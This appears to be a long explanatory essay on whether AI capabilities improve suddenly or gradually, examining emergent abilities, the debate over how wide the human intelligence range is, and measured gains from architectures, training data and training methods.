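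Zhao and colleagues still saw the clusters when they measured loss, so strict marking did not cause them. They found the same pattern when they reset part of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and retrained it with 80 different seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the training text, some copies learned the multiple-choice format and others never did. All copies of a model three times the size learned it. The addition task also had a real threshold, because models below a minimum size failed with every seed, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

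In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of sudden jumps. They studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right next token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models usually made this jump earlier in training, and some of the small ones never made it.

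The jumps coincided with changes in the attention heads, the parts of the model that select which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version of the model saved after a jump into the version saved before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the main obstacle had been learning which tokens to use. In a separate experiment with a one-layer model, the loss itself stayed flat and then dropped sharply. In the drop they examined most closely, two heads had just learned which few inputs determine one part of the answer.

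These models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are very simple, but the results suggest how sudden and smooth changes can occur together. A large model learns many such patterns at different times, so its average loss could fall smoothly even if it learned each pattern abruptly.

Both sides of the original dispute were therefore partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It adds that nobody yet knows how to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts also disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

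### When the jump in usefulness is real

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail metric but gradually under a finer one. The finer metric is usually better for understanding how a model works, but which metric is better for someone using the model depends on the task. A translation with one clumsy word in a hundred is nearly as good as a perfect one, so a test that fails it exaggerates the difference. But a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, and a metric that gives it 90% for the other digits hides the failure.

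*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether a jump is a mirage depends on what counts as mastering the task, not only on the metric's mathematical form. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is a mirage if partial success has value that the score ignores. If only complete success has value, the jump reflects a real increase in usefulness, even if the underlying ability improved only slightly.

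For example, suppose a job has 20 steps and takes a person an hour. An AI system can attempt it first, but someone then has to spend 10 minutes checking the result and do the whole job by hand if it is wrong. If f is the system's chance of success, the average time per job is

10 + 60(1 − f) minutes

A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of the jobs, so a job takes about 63 minutes on average with the system, longer than without it. At 99% per step, it completes 82% of the jobs, and the average falls to 21 minutes. Using the system takes the same time as working without it when it completes one job in six, which requires about 91.4% accuracy per step. An employer would have good reason to ignore every model below that level and might adopt one just above it, although the accuracy of the two models could differ by less than one percentage point per step.

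The jump in usefulness depends on the job as well as the model. If checking took one minute instead of ten, even the system with 90% accuracy per step would save some time, and the accuracy needed to break even would be much lower. If the job had 100 steps and checking still took ten minutes, even 99% accuracy per step would save less than half the time. A sudden rise in what people can do with a model may therefore come from a small technical improvement, faster checking or a change in the job, without a comparable jump in the model's ability.

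## The argument that small changes in design make large differences in intellect

A small technical gain can make a model much more useful without making it much more able. Some writers on AI expect something stronger. They think that a small change in a system's design could make the system itself far more able, and their main evidence comes from people. The argument goes like this:

1. Human brains are nearly alike in design.
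2. What people achieve with them differs enormously.
3. Small changes in design can therefore make large differences in ability.
4. Developers can make changes of this kind to AI systems.
5. AI may therefore go quickly from the level of a slow person to beyond that of the cleverest.

If the argument is right, there may be very little time between AI that is useful and AI that can outthink everyone.

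### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known illustration of the argument comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. He suggests that most people imagine a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On his own, longer scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, the last two very close together, and the line continues far to the right. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky thinks that only "engine tweaks" separate them.

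Yudkowsky showed this drawing at a conference in 2006, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that end for minds like a computer the size of Jupiter. He also thinks human brains are badly suited to science, because they evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat. People struggle even to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

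The essay is mostly about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's, and it doesn't estimate how long AI would take to reach his level. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, by Scott Alexander, explains what the argument implies about speed. If the gap between an average person and Einstein is as small as the drawing suggests, an AI that reached the average person's level on 1 January 2040 might reach Einstein's on 2 January.

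*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects arguments about sudden progress, quotes a similar argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai argues that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have had much the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, and he doubts that it contained separate improvements to many different parts. A comparable improvement in AI might therefore take only a few design changes, and a small team that was luckier or slightly more talented than its rivals could find them first.

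*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a forum post from 2024, uses Einstein as its example. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, he explained Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid), introduced special relativity and proposed that light comes in packets, or quanta. The post attributes his lead over other physicists to something like better hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before they train a network, such as its size and how fast it learns. His brain had not needed three times as much training as theirs. The post imagines Einstein at 6.4 standard deviations above the average and a great physics professor at 5.4, which would be 196 and 181 on the IQ scale.

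The post describes it as odd that such a modest step should matter so much. Doubling the computing power used in training seems a bigger change than one standard deviation, yet it might not turn a model at the professor's level into an Einstein. The post concludes that AI could improve very quickly near Einstein's level even without redesigning itself, although self-improvement may well matter more in the end.

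A more recent essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, goes further and predicts that a new kind of AI will replace language models. It estimates that this AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent with zero to 30 person-years of research. It too predicts a very sharp rise without self-improvement, but acknowledges that nothing like this has happened with language models.

### How alike brains are

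The shared parts on Yudkowsky's list don't prove much, because a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Human brains also differ noticeably in size. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's brain has a volume of 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains differed by 450 cubic centimetres, compared with 550 between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. Brain size is a weak guide to intelligence, and Alexander uses it only as a rough check. But it is one of the few differences in brains that are easy to measure, and by that measure the variation among people doesn't look tiny.

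It is safe to say that people's brains share a general layout. Whether the differences within that layout are small depends on what one measures, and nobody has a measure of "distance between brain designs" that would settle the question.

### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, collects evidence in *The range of human intelligence* that people's performance varies a great deal. In one edition of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. In a 1957 study of scientists, the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. The people compared had already chosen their field and were probably above average in it.

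Chess gives a more exact figure. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800 and a world champion about 2800. By the Elo formula, this 2,000-point lead means odds of 10^(2000/400), or 100,000 to one, in the champion's favor.

If the human range were narrow in the sense that matters for AI, programs should have crossed it quickly. AI Impacts finds that they mostly took decades:

| Game | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
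|---|---|---|
| Chess | from a rating of 1300 to 2800 | about 40 years |
| Checkers | from respectable amateur to beating the second-best player on record | about 40 years |
| Go | most of the way from beginner to top professional | about 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | from lower champion to better than the best champion | 2 or 3 years |

The quiz looks like an exception only because the programs started near the top of the range. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

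The choice of starting point also explains why Go once convinced Alexander that Yudkowsky was right. In 1997 the best program could beat an 11-year-old who gave it a large head start, and it took about twenty more years for a program to beat the champion Lee Sedol, 4–1, in March 2016. Progress looks much faster if measured from September 2015, when no program had won a fair game against a professional, because the win over Lee came only six months later.

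These records are evidence against a very quick crossing of the human range, though three of the four are for board games, which AI Impacts admits may not be typical. They also don't show how wide the range is, because even a narrow range takes a long time to cross if few people are working on the problem or computers are too slow.

### Broken copies of a good design

Even if people's brains are very similar and their abilities very different, it doesn't follow that a slightly different design makes a much better mind. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. The slow cars are good designs with something broken, such as a fuel tank, that takes an afternoon to fix. Someone trying to invent the car might look at the yard and conclude that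 once their own machine reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be as fast as the best, but getting from the first car to a rocket car takes about two centuries.

Harmful mutations are a reason to expect such broken copies among people. Each generation adds new mutations, and natural selection removes old ones. Suppose that each child has on average U new mutations that harm the brain, and that each mutation reduces the number of descendants by a fraction s. Selection then removes about that fraction of the existing mutations in every generation, so the number settles where losses equal gains:

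average number per person = U / s

With U = 1 and s = 0.01, people carry 100 of these mutations on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If each one lowers IQ by one point, mutations alone give IQ a standard deviation of about 10 points. The inputs are only illustrative, but none of them depends on how hard it is to design a better brain, so the spread would be the same whether that was easy or hard.

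Grace adds that the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed and took this as support for her point, since it shows that two brains can look alike and still differ in important ways.

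The same reader asks a harder question, which is whether computers, too, could quickly become better copies of one design. Grace answers that the best current AI is by definition the best that anyone has managed to build, and that it would be strange for so large a field to have an excellent design and only broken copies of it. This reply is generally good, but it leaves room for exceptions, because a fault in a training program can go unnoticed for months. Fixing such a fault could take an afternoon and greatly improve the AI.

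Grace calls the whole line of reasoning wrong, but the mutation account supports only the weaker claim that human variation is poor evidence about AI until biologists know more about its causes. The account explains the variation by something that has nothing to do with AI. AI Impacts gives an example of a cause that would make the variation more informative. If people became much smarter simply by using more energy for thinking, that would suggest that making an AI system bigger would make it much more capable.

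### Other explanations for the wide range

Alexander likes explanations based on harmful mutations but thinks this one doesn't solve the main puzzle. If the gap between a mouse and an average person is vast, it is strange that AI should spend most of its history in the small stretch between an average person and Einstein. He tries three other explanations.

Alexander suggests that brains may be powerful computers that perform badly on tasks they did not evolve to do. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs *Minecraft*. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it performs a few operations per second. A poor chess player may be using the brain in a similarly indirect way, while a master has found a way to use more of its real power. This explanation fits chess and mental arithmetic, but not driving.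 Spotting objects and steering around them should suit a brain that evolved for moving through forests, yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another possibility is that AI is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average falls within the human range even though it is never at a human level. Alexander accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average falls in that range so often.

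The explanation he finds most convincing is that the drawing is wrong. People may be so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained 4 points a year would reach the chimpanzee's score after five years and Einstein's 45 years after that, spending most of that time within the human range.

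The only real measure he finds that resembles such a scale is the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (fivefold, compared with threefold from chimpanzee to person), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger by subtraction (5 points, compared with 2).

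Alexander points out that a wide human range isn't entirely reassuring. If evolution produced so much intelligence in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as anyone who has a hydrogen bomb can make a larger one by adding hydrogen. He also cites the physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could in theory produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. Many small repairs like those Grace describes might then add up to a large increase in intelligence.

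### One model in two sets of units

Some of this dispute isn't about facts. Take three physicists who make 1, 10 and 100 discoveries. One observer puts their abilities at 0, 1 and 2, and concludes that each small step in ability multiplies the results by ten:

discoveries = 10^x

Another observer puts their abilities at 1, 10 and 100, and concludes that the gaps in ability are huge and that discoveries simply rise in proportion:

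discoveries = y, where y = 10^x

Counting more discoveries could not show which observer is right, because both formulas predict the same counts. A small gap with a steep effect on discoveries and a large gap with a proportional effect are the same model in different units.

The argument is definite only if the size of a change in design can be measured separately from its effect on intellect. In the discussion of the 2008 essay, one reader proposed two scales, one for how much work it takes to design a mind and the other for what the mind can accomplish. Evolution took far longer to produce people from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees than to produce the differences between people, so the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the first scale, though they may be far apart on the second. Yudkowsky replied that he meant whatever in a mind produces accomplishments, not the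 accomplishments themselves, since one could make the gap as large as one liked by counting how often each mind had invented general relativity.

Forecasts about AI need a measure of how much work a design change takes engineers. The evolutionary record doesn't provide one, because evolution improves brains by trial and error over generations. A change that took evolution a million years could take a programmer a day, and a change that evolution made quickly could take programmers much longer.

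### Being first

A commenter on *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* objects that Einstein's record may also exaggerate his lead. If physicists have solved every problem up to difficulty 100, because many of them can work at that level, then someone who can work at 103 finds three levels of untouched problems, while someone at 100 finds none. If a colleague at 102 had arrived earlier, the person at 103 would have had only one level left. On this view, Einstein was somewhat more insightful than everyone else and so got there first, which is almost no evidence of how much ability he had in absolute terms.

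Luck and timing could widen the gap further. If a dozen equally good scientists each pick a different approach, the one whose approach works may look like a genius. A physicist born in 1500 or 1950 would have faced different open problems from one born in 1879.

Some of Einstein's lead is hard to explain this way, however. Most physicists rejected his light quanta for years, even after Robert Millikan's experiments had confirmed the predictions. Opinion shifted only after Arthur Compton's discovery in 1923, eighteen years after Einstein's paper, which is a long delay if he was only slightly ahead of his peers. Yet Max Planck had already used packets of energy in a formula before 1905 without seeing how much they implied, so Einstein may have added boldness as much as brainpower. Von Neumann reportedly envied Einstein's intuition for physics, and Einstein lacked von Neumann's skill in mathematics,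 so the two seem to have had different talents rather than neighbouring positions on one scale.

Shockley had his own explanation for unequal output, which *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* summarises. To produce a paper, a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles, such as thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it and recognising a worthwhile result. Output then depends on the product of these abilities. If there are eight hurdles and one researcher is a third better at each, that researcher publishes

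(4/3)⁸ ≈ 10

times as many papers, which matches the tenfold differences that Shockley observed. A change that improved only one ability by a third would raise output by only a third. Dai's argument therefore needs a change that helps with nearly everything at once. The general factor, *g*, makes such changes conceivable in people, but it doesn't show that they are small or easy to find.

Another problem with data on exceptional performers is that a list of past winners includes people who were merely lucky, which makes differences in ability look larger than they are. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of the research, concentrates on performance that one could have predicted beforehand. It focuses on how much of the total output comes from the top 1% or 0.1%, rather than on how far a typical person is from the average.

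The effect of being first still matters for AI. A system only slightly better than the best mathematicians could solve many open problems soon after overtaking them. To outsiders, this would look like a sudden jump in ability, though the system might have improved no faster than in the year before.

### What evolution tuned and what developers tune

Yudkowsky's remark about deer points to a further weakness in the argument. If evolution never selected people for abstract physics, most brains are poorly tuned for it, and a small change could make a large difference. A commenter on the 2024 post suggests that Einstein's brain had such a change. The same may be true of people with savant syndrome, who have one extraordinary skill alongside serious disabilities. On this view, most people are like a capable language model that has had extra training only on finding food and raising children.

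AI companies, by contrast, deliberately train and adjust their models for mathematics, programming and science. They have probably found most of the small changes that would help a lot, so an Einstein-sized leap from changing a few settings is less likely. A sensible qualification in the same discussion is that somebody could still achieve a leap by tuning a model for a task nobody had thought of, or by finding a better method of tuning.

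One can also ask what the human range costs in computing power. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, gained 2 to 4 standard deviations among human Go players for each tenfold increase in computation. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to well beyond the best (7.5) would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI that is level with the best people, the reply expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that lower rate applied to the whole climb, the factor would be

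10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

One commenter estimates that the one standard deviation that supposedly separated Einstein from a great professor would require about 2 to 3 times as much compute at AlphaZero's rate, and nearly 7 times as much at the lower rate. Engineers can use these multiples to compare steps in intellect, and by this measure the human range is moderate.

### Chimpanzees and people

The comparison with chimpanzees is older than language models and doesn't depend on geniuses. Richard Ngo calls it intuitively compelling in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lines separating, which was much faster than any earlier progress in evolution. AI might therefore reach a point where it starts to improve very rapidly. In a debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky predicted that at some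 sufficiently high level AI would take off as humans did from earlier hominids. Christiano expected gradual improvement in how well and how fast AI does each task.

Christiano responds to the comparison by arguing that evolution selected individuals for having surviving offspring, and that the ability of groups to build up knowledge, including science, was close to a side effect. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for that ability, so an easy improvement to it could remain unused for millions of years and then have a sudden effect. AI developers look for useful improvements all the time, so they would more likely find each one early and gain from it gradually.

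Ngo asks whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. One commenter thinks there must have been such changes, since people exist, and asks whether AI developers would overlook changes that were just as simple and powerful. That seems the better question, and we can't answer it by studying chimpanzees. Ngo found Christiano's reply open to criticism but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast rise.

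An alternative explanation is social learning. In experiments, people are much better than chimpanzees at copying others and working out what others intend. Small children even copy steps that serve no purpose. In an interview that AI Impacts summarises, the economist Robin Hanson says that research on human uniqueness attributes culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain rather than to a clearly different architecture.

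A simple calculation shows how a modest improvement in copying could have a huge effect. Let each generation pass on a share r of what it knows and discover an amount a of its own. Knowledge then levels off at

K = a / (1 − r)

If each generation passes on 50% of what it knows, people eventually know twice what one generation could discover. If it passes on 90%, they know ten times what one generation could discover, and at 99%, a hundred times. A brain that copies 99% may be only slightly better than one that copies 90%, and each generation is no better at discovering things.

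This supports the claim that a small change in design can have large results, but the results take a long time to appear. At 99%, people need about a hundred generations to get most of the way to the new level. The physicists of 1905 probably had much the same brains as people tens of thousands of years earlier, who had no physics at all. Yudkowsky has accepted part of this. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes his remark that children who grow up without human contact lack an important piece of mental "software", and that a machine that loses a few gears can lose far more of its function than the gears' share of its weight. He thinks AI could rebuild this software quickly.

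Language models start with much of human culture because developers train them on human writing. If culture was the main cause of the human leap, AI has already gained much of the benefit, and the chimpanzee comparison gives less reason to expect another leap of the same kind.

### Yudkowsky's revision

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was how wrong the drawing of the village idiot and Einstein had been. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and partly blamed youthful idealism. He added that his critics had rarely been willing to bet against him and that he had won when they did, apparently referring to a wager about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also argued that AI's move from the village idiot's level towards Einstein's had so far taken less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years, and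 that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about what he had conceded, since the essay's main point was that there is room for intelligence above Einstein's. He then explained that he still believed this, but had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

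That is a substantial concession. In his debate with Hanson, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews, Yudkowsky defined a fast rise as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He was describing AI that improves itself and ends up far smarter than anything else, so AI's slow crossing of the human range doesn't strictly refute him. But it counts against the idea that the range is so narrow that AI would cross it almost immediately.

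Some of his defenders think that language models reached their abilities by an unusual route. One argues that developers gave a moderately intelligent system an enormous amount of knowledge, which makes up for much of the intelligence it lacks. In this account, extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence would, so AI crosses the human range slowly, even though small differences between brains may still separate fools from geniuses. As evidence, the defender notes that a person learns far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does.

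The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because programs can easily play millions of games against themselves, so researchers have had little reason to make them learn from only a thousand. Game-playing networks are also perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data.

Another defence is that a model learning by imitating internet text quickly reaches a roughly human level, because ordinary people wrote most of that text. To go further it would need examples of genius, which are scarce, so progress should slow near the top of the human range. A critic answered that METR's time horizons had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before.

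### The crossing by late 2026

The imitation defence weakened in November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement about prime numbers since 1859, so there was no successful proof to imitate. Alexander had once used the same problem to illustrate a sudden rise, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. If AI reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1, it took another two to two and a half years to reach the proof. On that estimate, AI crossed the human range in mathematics much faster than in chess, but it took far longer than a few weeks.

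The crossing is less complete in other areas. *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models of 2026 still made mistakes on questions about pictures that nearly any adult can answer. A single date for passing the village idiot or Einstein would hide this unevenness. The starting date is also debatable, because earlier models could write better essays than many people. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 lengthens the crossing in mathematics to four years.

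The speed of the crossing also does not confirm that small changes in design caused it. AI companies changed their training methods in those years, but they also used far more computing power and employed many more researchers. And the proof of a famous conjecture is the kind of result that makes a small lead over the best people look enormous.

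## How much new designs and training methods have gained

AI developers can measure how much a design change helps without comparing AI to human brains. They can train one model with the change and one without it, then compare how much computation each needs to reach the same result.

A model's architecture specifies the parts of its network and how numbers pass between them. Its training method is everything developers do to set its parameters, such as choosing the training text, adjusting the parameters after each batch of text and, later, rewarding good answers.

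### Measuring a gain in computation

The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a developer would need to reach the same performance without it:

gain = computation without the improvement / computation with it

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained a small language model for 50,000 steps and recorded its loss. A version with three improvements reached the same loss after about 14,400 steps. The improvements therefore made training about 3.5 times as efficient (50,000 / 14,400), saving 71% of the computation.

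A gain of 2 halves the cost of reaching a given score, but it doesn't make a model twice as capable. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a score of 40% on a coding task costs $10 million and a score of 60% costs $100 million. If the company still spends $10 million after a twofold gain, the effect is the same as doubling the computation. Ten times the computation adds 20 percentage points in this example, so twice the computation would add about 6 (20 × log₁₀ 2), raising the score from 40% to about 46%, provided that each doubling adds the same amount.

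Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. If these gains multiply, about thirteen small ones equal one 10x gain, since 1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7.

### An experiment on a small GPT-2

Sanderson and colleagues, who work at the University of Chicago, tested five published improvements on scaled-down versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. Epoch AI published an account of the work by one of them, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

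| Change | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | encode how far apart two tokens are | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | arranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
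| Multi-query attention | makes attention heads share some of their data | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. Multi-query and sparse attention had gains below 1 in the smaller model but made little difference in the larger one. Josephson calls such changes compute-dependent because they help only in large training runs. The other three changes count as compute-independent, although their combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model.

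The two figures just below 1 may be too low. At 110 million parameters, the versions with multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. The measure also leaves out savings from running the same operations faster, which is how FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

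This experiment could not measure the largest advances, so Sanderson and colleagues estimated them from published results. The most important is the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It matched the best earlier system on a translation test with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain, and another comparison gave a gain of about 50-fold. For mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, they estimated a 7- to 11-fold gain.

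### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

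For the whole period from 2012 to 2023, their estimate of the total gain is roughly

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 3.7 comes from a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more text, and 2.6 from all the other changes they counted. Most of those other changes gained less than 2 each. On a logarithmic scale, the two largest advances account for 88% of the total.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this extends the trend over about five orders of magnitude. Estimates for single advances also disagree. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts gives a gain of a factor of 2, while the estimate from Chicago is 7 to 11.

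When a gain grows with scale, efficiency can seem to improve every year without any new invention. Suppose the Transformer was 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody changed the Transformer in those seven years, so that it was no more efficient than the 2018 version, its efficiency measured against the LSTM would have risen tenfold.

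Scale also affects who can find the next large gain. Wei Dai's argument about von Neumann's brain suggested that a small team might find it first. But if the best ideas look useless in small models, a small team may discard them. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips.

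### Estimates from 2026

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he could train a model that beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73. OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's conclusion that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Byrnes suggests that the total might break down as follows:

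| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better architecture and learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

These factors are guesses, but an experiment from September 2026 supports the large share attributed to text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. Better text produced a 12-fold gain, and better designs produced a 3.7-fold gain.

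Multiplying those two factors gives 44, but when Patel and Han measured both changes together, they found a gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap. Changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 produced only a 7.9-fold gain when combined. Multiplying the gains from published improvements can therefore greatly overstate what a developer gets from using them all.

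These experiments used small models and public methods. Estimates for the leading companies' models are higher and much less certain. In 2025 Amodei guessed that methods improved about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Byrnes thinks Amodei may be counting some hardware improvements twice. He estimates the total gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer, at less than tenfold.

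The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given level. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which saves a lot of computation but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the larger one. The figure of 60 is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models improve. For running models rather than training them, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut costs by about a factor of three each year.

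### Many small steps

The best-documented case of gradual improvement is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text. The 2024 baseline took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later reached 2 minutes 20 seconds.

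The first 15-fold improvement combined 21 changes to almost every part of the system, including the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the attention heads, the precision of the numbers and the software version. None of the changes had to be a breakthrough, because if all 21 had contributed equally, each would have made training only about 14% faster (15^(1/21) ≈ 1.14).

By April 2026 the total improvement was 31-fold. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that entrants imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. So much of the improvement came from collecting years of earlier research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the MIT study, spreads the gains over the period since GPT-2 and gets a factor of about 1.6 a year.

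AI agents can now do some of this work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The better agent cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

However, the speedrun is weak evidence against large steps. Its rules fix the size of the model, so a design that helps only in larger models would never win. Entrants also started with a Transformer, so the largest known step came before the contest began. And some of the winning tricks probably don't work in bigger models.

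Researchers' incentives may make other progress curves look smoother. On a benchmark where every model scores zero, nobody can tell whether a change helped, so few people work on it. Once scores start to rise, many teams join in and add small gains. The published curve then mostly covers the period after they joined and shows little of the step that made their work possible. Researchers are especially likely to neglect tests that are expensive to run or hard to mark, such as whether a model can complete a university course by itself.

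This argument is consistent with the later smoothness being real. If thousands of people are looking for improvements, they will probably find most of them one at a time. But the argument makes past benchmark curves a worse guide to an approach that hardly anyone is working on.

### Rare large steps

AI Impacts has looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance that takes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with roughly human-level general ability. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same improvement:

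size in years = (actual result − expected result) / usual gain per year

If a measure usually rises 10 points a year and a new machine scores 155 when the trend predicted 105, the discontinuity is five years of usual progress. AI Impacts found that computer chess had a discontinuity of slightly more than five years in 2007.

Discontinuities of more than ten years' progress seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not completed its search. It leaves out measures that start from zero, because the formula would count any new product, such as the first Xootr scooter, as infinitely many years of progress.

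AI Impacts then asks whether human-level AI is likely to be an exception. One reason to think so is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm that somebody could discover in one step. But large discontinuities are rare even though people have discovered many simple things, so this argument needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other simple discoveries.

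Another reason is that a company could run a huge number of copies as soon as it had built one such system. All software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make a jump matter more, but it doesn't explain where the jump came from.

A jump might also come from uneven skills. An AI system can replace a person in a job only when its weakest necessary skill is good enough, and by then its other skills may be far better than a person's. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might already be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people usually adopt the strong skills first, as drivers did with computer navigation.

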